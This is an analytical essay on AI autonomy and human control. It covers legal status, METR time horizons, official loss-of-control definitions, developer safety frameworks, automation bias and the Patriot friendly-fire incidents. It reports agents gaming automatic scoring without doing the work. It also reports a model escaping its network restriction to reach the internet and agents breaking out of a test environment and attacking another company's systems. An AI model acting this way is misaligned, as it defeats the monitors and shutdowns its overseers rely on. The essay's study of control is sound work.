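If no person seems responsible for a machine's actions, one option is to make the machine itself liable. The European Parliament considered this in a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the Commission to study several options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was to create, in the long run, a special legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

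The resolution defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence", and described this autonomy as purely technological. The Parliament was mainly concerned with robots that learn from experience and act in unforeseeable ways. It argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less one can treat them as simple tools in somebody's hands. This argument relies on task autonomy, combined with Matthias's worry about prediction. Taken literally, the quoted phrase suggests a robot beyond control, but the Parliament elsewhere called for robots to have obvious opt-out mechanisms, or kill switches.

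Critics often replied, correctly, that robots have no consciousness or moral autonomy, but that doesn't settle whether the law can treat them as persons. The law treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, even though it has no conscience apart from the people in it. A better, practical objection is that a robot has no money unless somebody provides it, so injured people would depend on an insurance policy or fund that the law could require without making the robot a person. The new status might also let manufacturers shift their liabilities to a robot that couldn't pay. More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields made objections of this kind in an open letter in 2018.

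In an October 2020 resolution on liability for AI, the Parliament changed its position and found it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. It reasoned that the harm they do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them, which is essentially the reply to the responsibility gap.

### The machine as inventor and artist

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, wanted courts to recognise what machines do by themselves in patent and copyright law. He applied for patents in several countries on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. In the United States he also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author and described the picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on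 a machine".

Stephen Thaler has lost nearly everywhere he has tried to have his AI systems legally recognized as inventors or authors. The UK Supreme Court held in December 2023 that an inventor must be a natural person under British patent law. It also rejected his argument that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright law requires a human author, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later.

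These cases concerned only task autonomy. Nobody disputed that Thaler built and ran the machines, could choose whether to use their output and could switch them off whenever he liked. The courts largely accepted his account of how independently the machines had worked, without investigating it, and asked whether the law allowed a machine to be an inventor or author.

That description lost him an argument he might have won. The British judges remarked that the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor himself and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. The American court refused to consider his argument that making and using the machine made him the picture's author, because he had told the Copyright Office that the picture had no human author. It added that people can still hold the copyright in work they make with the help of AI. An artist who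 wants to own the copyright in a picture therefore has good reason to emphasize her own contribution, while a company facing a lawsuit may want to minimize its part in the harm.

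## How the two senses apply to general-purpose AI agents

The same AI agent may fix a software bug and compare insurance policies. Engineers can describe an aircraft's task autonomy by listing a few functions, but nobody could list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Evaluators instead give agents many tasks of very different lengths and record which ones the agents complete without help.

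### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

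METR uses a logistic curve, which one can write like this:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to be more reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's summary that the best public models in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (range 5 to 61) and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. A single curve through those two points has b = 2/3. On that curve, a model would have about a 31% chance of completing a forty-hour task, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. These last two figures are calculated from the curve, since METR would need many more tasks, including very short ones, to measure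 a 99% horizon accurately. Still, the 99% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a company's payroll.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold each year. When METR introduced this measure in March 2025, it estimated that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year.

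### What the number leaves out

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

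The human times are also less certain for long tasks, which now matter most. METR's January 2026 set of 228 tasks included 31 that take a person eight hours or more. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours made with that set were unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates.

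Metavert reports that METR reviewed AI agents' successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate. For example, an agent might satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the work.

METR's standard tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The people who attempt them know as little about the background as a new employee would. In Antsaklis's terms, the tasks have demanding goals but few uncertainties. When METR added work that needs more judgement, models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A time horizon of a week is therefore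 strong evidence about self-contained technical tasks but much weaker evidence about a week of office work.

### A long horizon and an off-switch

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. Many readers mistake it for the length of time an agent can act by itself, a reading METR rejects. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person a week may take an agent a day. Conversely, a very simple program that checks a website every minute can run unattended for years.

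The time-horizon formula also doesn't measure whether people can interrupt an agent. METR limits how long each run may last and how much text the model may process, so people can stop every agent it measures. Suppose a company installs two copies of the same model. One runs on an isolated computer that switches off at six every evening. The other runs on rented servers whose only administrator has left without telling anyone the password. Both copies have the same time horizon, but nobody at the company can stop the second one as long as the server bill is paid.

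OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was autonomous in the first sense in the summer of 2026. The company had trained the model for long tasks and let some employees use it. OpenAI found that persistence helped the model solve hard, open-ended problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Even though the model could work on long tasks, OpenAI could still pause access to it, and did so after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

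A long task horizon may still affect how much goes wrong before somebody intervenes, and a skilled enough model might be harder to contain. Evaluators would have to test the containment as well as the model to establish either effect.

### Three official descriptions of losing control

Governments and regulators have tried to say what it would mean for people to lose control of such a system. The three most prominent texts differ in what they require:

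- **The International AI Safety Report 2026**, a review of the research backed by more than 30 countries, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.
- **The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025)**, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. It means risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
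- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Its definition of catastrophic risk instead includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

| | International report | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | Everyone's control of a system | People's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | The control of the developer or user |
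| Must control be hard to regain? | Yes | No | No |
| Must there be injury or damage? | No | No | Yes, or a risk of it on a large scale |
| Must the model resist people? | No | No | For "evading", probably; for "loss of control", probably not |

The word "anyone" in the international report means that its description covers only models that nobody controls. If thieves steal a model and use it for fraud, the developer has lost control but the thieves have it, so the theft would fall outside the description. SB 53 deals with stolen models in a separate clause. The law's phrase "developer or user" might also cover a model that follows its user's instructions but escapes the limits its developer set, though a court would have to decide that.

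The code's wording comes closest to describing a machine beyond human control, but the word "reliably" makes its standard easier to meet. A shutdown command that works nine times out of ten is hardly reliable, even though it leaves people with some control. Because the code has no clause about regaining control, a brief failure could reveal the risk it describes even if engineers fixed the fault quickly.

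Under both the report's and the code's definitions, humans can lose control of a model that doesn't resist them. The code mentions deception, power-seeking, misalignment with human intent and resistance to changes in a model's goals only as things from which the risk "may emerge". The company that lost its server password could therefore face this risk even if its model would have obeyed any instruction it received.

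SB 53 addresses control of AI models in several clauses. One refers to a model evading control, which seems to require that the model do something to escape it. A drone with a broken antenna, for example, has not evaded its pilot. Another clause lists "loss of control" among the critical safety incidents that developers must report to the state, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define the phrase, so the ordinary meaning probably applies, which includes cases without any resistance, such as a driver losing control of a car on ice.

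Another clause concerns a model that carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This requires only that people are absent, so the clause would still apply if an operator had stepped away but could have stopped the model. It describes an agent with task autonomy and nobody in or on the loop, while the clause about evasion describes an agent that is beyond human control.

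These clauses cover only large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A legislature has good reason to set such a threshold before imposing duties on companies, but the threshold is based on the consequences of losing control rather than the loss itself. A model that escaped from its developer and did nothing afterwards would be as far beyond human control as one that shut down a power grid.

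### Control that people give away

All three texts are easier to apply to an agent that escapes than to one whose users gradually hand over their work. The port that dismissed its crane schedulers is a difficult case. Its manager can still switch the program off, so the port has not lost the ability described in the EU code, and the program has not evaded anyone's control under SB 53. Under the international report, whether the port has lost control depends on whether weeks of queuing ships make it "extremely costly" to take back control. The report's 2025 edition allowed for such cases by distinguishing passive loss of control from active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human oversight.

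*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* breaks the two routes into steps. In the escape route, an AI system's harmful actions spread and people's attempts to intervene fail. In the other, people transfer important authority to AI, gradually lose influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. According to the article, each step needs its own evidence. Delegating authority is not in itself a permanent loss of influence, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

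That seems right, and it suggests different checks. Engineers can test the barriers around an agent to find out whether it could escape. Managers could switch the system off for a day and see whether staff can still do the work, to find out whether the organisation has handed over too much. The port might fail that test even though its agent had only ever scheduled cranes.

### "Autonomy" in developers' safety frameworks

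AI companies have their own definitions of autonomy in addition to the official ones. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A typical framework sets thresholds and lists the safeguards the company will need if a model crosses one. Several early versions had a threshold for autonomy.

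OpenAI's framework of late 2023 listed "model autonomy" as a risk category, as Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes. A model would reach the top level of the category if it could survive and copy itself on the internet with minimal human instruction, copy itself out of the company's computers despite the existing security, or do AI research entirely by itself. The first two abilities could put a model beyond human control. The third is task autonomy, which a model could have without ever leaving the company's computers.

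OpenAI separated these in the next version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, which has no general category for autonomy. It tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. "Long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became research topics without fixed thresholds of their own. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Replication and adaptation includes the ability to resist shutdown, whether on instruction or on the model's own initiative.

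OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026), but in November it was still rating new models on the same levels. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity.

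OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The quoted words describe task autonomy. They don't mean that the model would do this unasked or that nobody could stop it, and OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards on the assumption that people could control its use.

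Other companies have made similar changes. Feng and colleagues quote an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which put models with "low-level autonomous capabilities" in a class of significantly higher risk. In 2024 Anthropic adopted a more specific threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could independently acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The September 2025 version instead has a level for a model that is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that without further safeguards the company could not rule out the model undermining human control.

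Nearly all of these thresholds describe what a model *can* do, with little about what it tends to do or who supervises it. Developers have a good reason for this, since they can test a model's abilities before release, while its behaviour may change with the setting and its supervision depends partly on customers. But ability is only part of the danger. Two models that can both copy themselves onto rented servers would reach the same threshold, even if one copied itself whenever it could and the other had never done so unprompted.

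One threshold in Anthropic's February 2026 policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent, goal-directed work and subterfuge. Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so a company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access to such assets, without training a new one.

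A developer's thresholds may also differ from the law's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the definitions the company uses for legal compliance. When a company announces that a model has reached a threshold, readers therefore can't draw conclusions about control without knowing what that threshold measures.

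### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would forbid the highest level of autonomy instead of managing it. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made the best-known argument for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). It has four main premises:

1. Agents differ in how much of a program's course the AI model determines. At the lowest level, the model only processes text and has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, it chooses between branches of the program, then decides how to use tools, then decides which steps to take and when to finish. At the top, it writes and runs new code.
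2. Each step up this scale transfers control from people to the system.
3. The more control people give up, the greater the risks to them. An agent that can act in more ways can do more damage when it makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it, and people may trust it too much to notice.
4. The benefits of the top level do not justify its risks, because agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of the two.

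"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" recommends clear levels of autonomy, better means of human control and ways to verify that agents stay within safe limits. To show why people should remain involved, it cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the report with other warning systems and recognised the mistake.

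How independently a system performs tasks can vary separately from how much control people have over it. An agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer is highly independent, but it is still under control if a programmer is watching with a stop button. A program that emailed customers about unpaid bills had little independence, yet nobody controlled it for a while after its owner left the company. People who let a model choose the next step can still interrupt it unless they also remove the stop button or stop paying attention.

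The objection matters in practice because coding agents that write and run programs are now ordinary products. Taken literally, the top level would include all of them, even those that ask for permission before every command. Feng and colleagues, who cite the article, instead treat the user's role as a choice developers can make for an agent of any ability.

Mitchell and her colleagues could still reasonably reply that writing code is a sign that an agent needs stronger barriers, even if it doesn't show that the barriers have failed. An agent limited to ten functions can do only what those functions allow, and its developer can examine all ten. An agent that writes its own code can do anything the computer permits, which may include interfering with the means of control. Mitchell and her colleagues also describe full autonomy more narrowly in places, as the ability to write and run code "beyond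 predefined constraints". By that description, a coding agent inside a working barrier is not fully autonomous.

The narrower version of their conclusion is much easier to accept, since few people would defend building an agent that cannot be constrained. But developers still have to find out whether their constraints work.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI discovered that one of its constraints did not work. The company was testing an unreleased research model on an information search task. The model should have had no internet access, but it gained limited access and sent queries to a public chatbot, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It had already paused for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and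 attacked Hugging Face's systems.

Human control was strongest in monitoring what the model was doing. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later.

The alert should have triggered an automatic shutdown but did not, and the model's run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The model was never beyond human control in the strict sense, because a person could stop it and eventually did. During those hours, though, OpenAI was depending on one person for a shutdown it had designed to be automatic.

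OpenAI kept partial control over the model's aim. The model was still working on the question researchers had given it, and in that respect it was more like the loyal aide than the disobedient one. But the researchers also wanted it to work offline, and it did not. It is harder to tell whether they could have changed its course. The network restriction, which should have automatically kept the model offline, had failed. Neither Kahn nor TechSpot describes an attempt to redirect the model while it ran, and stopping it was the sensible response anyway.

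They also don't describe any resistance to the shutdown. The network restriction and the automatic shutdown were both part of OpenAI's own equipment, and a model can keep running when a stop mechanism fails even if it did nothing to oppose being stopped. Still, this differs from a broken antenna because the model's own actions took it past the restriction. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with further alignment work.

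The official descriptions classify the incident differently. It was not loss of control in the international report's sense, since OpenAI regained full control the same day at a modest cost. It does show the risk described in the EU code, because the shutdown failed when OpenAI needed it and so was not reliable. Under SB 53, the model arguably evaded its developer's control, but querying a chatbot fell far short of the harm that the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires.

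OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do. Any internet access by one of these models triggers an alert to the security team and an automatic pause. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a central system called Control Room cuts off a research model within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to halt. OpenAI also has teams of its models try to break out of the test environments, and it does not claim that a breach is impossible.

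The 35 seconds matter less because they begin only when the instruction arrives, and in September more than two hours passed between the alert and the manual stop. The automatic pause would do more to shorten such a delay, but it is also the kind of mechanism that failed, so its value depends on how often OpenAI tests it. Control Room also halts the most capable research models when it becomes unavailable itself, which may be a better safeguard. A lost connection would then stop the model, whereas the drone kept flying after it lost its radio link.

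## Whether independent performance erodes human control

OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed suddenly, and a person knew about the problem within minutes. Human control may also fade slowly while every machine works as designed, because the people in charge get used to leaving it alone. The landmine and the chess engine show that task autonomy and being beyond control can occur separately. But more of the first may still tend to bring about the second, and the argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

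1. People hand over tasks that machines do well.
2. Once they have handed over a task, they check the machine's work less often, more quickly or with less skill.
3. People who no longer exercise control with understanding lose it in practice, even if they keep the authority and the off-switch.
4. More task autonomy therefore tends to put systems beyond control.

This worry is much older than AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the "ironies of automation". *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails.

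### What people hand over

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. How closely the users checked its work depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately did not check unimportant work, but several only realised they had been careless when an output turned out to be wrong.

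People also delegate because supervising is tedious. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article in Understanding AI, describes its writer's experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. The writer often didn't understand the requests, grew tired of them, and gave the agent blanket permission for many common commands. The first premise may therefore overstate people's caution, since they don't always wait for evidence that the machine does the job well before delegating to it.

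But people sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a disease of the esophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Such cases show that people don't automatically delegate to machines, but not that they stay as wary after the machine has been right for months.

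### Checking a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

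Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The researchers made up the suggestions, and clinics would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases. They also compared good advice with bad advice, so the fall combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

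In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to conclude that false AI marks don't influence experts, especially given the earlier mammography results.

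People may also follow advice they don't much trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. Effort partly explains why people accept wrong advice. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work.

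Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with AI agents. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

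Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect after finding it, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Python beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

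These experiments show that people miss many errors, but not that they miss more as machines become more capable, which is the second premise. The closest evidence for that premise is a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite. In the studies it covered, people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Results can improve even when people check less. If a machine errs in 10% of cases and people catch half of its errors, 5% of the results are wrong. With a better machine that errs in 1% of cases, only 1% are wrong even if people catch nothing. The second arrangement is safer on average, but nobody is correcting the machine. People who care mainly about accuracy may welcome the change, while those who worry about rare disasters or tampering with the machine have reason not to.

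Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification exercise in which they could revise their answer after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues can't prove that this teaching caused the difference. The exercise was also a survey that took about 12 minutes, so it demanded little sustained vigilance.

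### Twelve real checks an hour

Even a skilled and suspicious reviewer can do little if recommendations arrive too quickly. Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company receives 120 recommendations an hour and needs five minutes to check one properly. She can check 12 of them, or 10%, and must approve the other 108 unread to keep up. Suppose also that the system errs in 4% of cases and that she catches 60% of the errors in the cases she checks.

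Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of recommendations she checks, and q the share of errors that a check catches. If she picks cases at random, the error rate after her review is:

e × (1 − c × q) = 4% × (1 − 0.10 × 0.60) = 3.76%

She catches 6% of the errors, or about one every three and a half hours, which lowers the error rate only from 4% to 3.76%. The company could still truthfully say that a person approves every decision.

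More training for the reviewer would barely help. Even if she caught every error in the recommendations she checked, the error rate would still be 3.6%. If checks catch 60% of errors, the company would have to check 100 of the 120 recommendations to halve the original error rate. That would take more than eight reviewers, and the company might not want the software at that cost.

Better selection of cases to check would help much more. If the software flagged doubtful cases so that her 12 checks covered half of the errors, she would catch 30% of all errors and reduce the error rate to 2.8%. But she would then depend on the software to identify where it was likely to be wrong.

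### Skills that people stop using

Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their checks useful. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Because of a trial, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

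The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

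The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when the software wasn't helping. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, and it might pass if the clinics removed the software for good.

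No group of doctors went without the software throughout, so the fall in detection could have come from something else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, where some decline was likely by chance.

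Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, compared with 28.4% before they had any software, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Either the doctors had become too inattentive for the software to make up for it, or the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation but can't rule out the second with their data.

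Other research suggests that AI does not weaken expert skills. An editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal". The claim that AI does weaken these skills is therefore plausible but unproven. If it does, it affects control indirectly, by giving doctors a reason to leave the software on. The Polish doctors could switch it off whenever the trial allowed, but patients would then be worse protected than before the clinics installed it.

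### When a crew has seconds

In semi-automatic mode, the American Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that engineers adapted the automatic mode from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more things to mistake for a missile. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to trust it after they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

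During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first incident, the system misidentified a British Tornado as a missile designed to destroy air defences. The Americans fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's two crew members, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing before someone had checked the target again. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18.

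This incident is good evidence for the third premise. The officer had full authority over the launchers, and the standby setting existed to let people decide whether to fire. But the officer either didn't know or had forgotten what the system would do next, so an order to ready the launchers caused them to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with such systems, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

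The general who asked for help afterwards described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at staying vigilant that long and then intervening correctly. He considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require.

Problems besides the automatic mode contributed to the Patriot's friendly fire. A Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the system had too much autonomy and its crews too small a role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported, but the panel also blamed poor systems for identifying friendly aircraft and a failure to combine data from different sensors. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied" because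 training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

Inadequate training is partly a separate cause, since the Army could have trained its crews better with the same equipment. But automation may also have encouraged the Army to neglect training. Hawley writes that one of the most common myths about automation is that more of it requires less expertise, and reports that the Army reduced both training and crew experience after 1991.

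The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. This restored human control, which suggests that such a loss need not be permanent. But it also largely removed the Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack calls for a high level of automation.

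### Approving, monitoring and interrupting

The supervisor of a coding agent usually has more time than a Patriot crew. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience. Those with around ten sessions stop it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users stop it in about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

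Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Users who don't approve individual actions have more reason to interrupt, so the two trends are consistent with each other. They also fit Anthropic's view that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

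The figures don't establish which reading is right, because they measure how often people intervened but not how often they should have. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. New users have to approve actions unless they change the default setting, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering that setting. People who reach 750 sessions also probably like the product more than those who gave up after ten.

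In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, as a good monitor would. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. Software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can run it and see whether it works before releasing it, whereas a lawyer might have to repeat much of an agent's research to check it.

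Whether anything was lost depends on how much control the old approvals provided. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of this. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

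An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so requiring a person's approval as well as the check would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. The testers may also have been unusually careless because they weren't working on their own projects. Ordinary users approved 97% of such requests, though most were probably harmless, but they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People can understand a plan and have an opinion about it, while the fiftieth request to run a command is mostly an obstacle to them. People who stop approving each command but keep reading plans may give up very little control.

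### Control that automation adds

Opponents of the erosion argument can even argue that automation often gives people control they never had. Before the shop's manager lets the software place orders, she can run it on last year's sales and see what it would have bought. She can set a spending limit and have the software stop if it orders twice the usual amount of anything. She can also keep a log of every order and the forecast behind it, while few managers have a complete record of why a human buyer placed an order.

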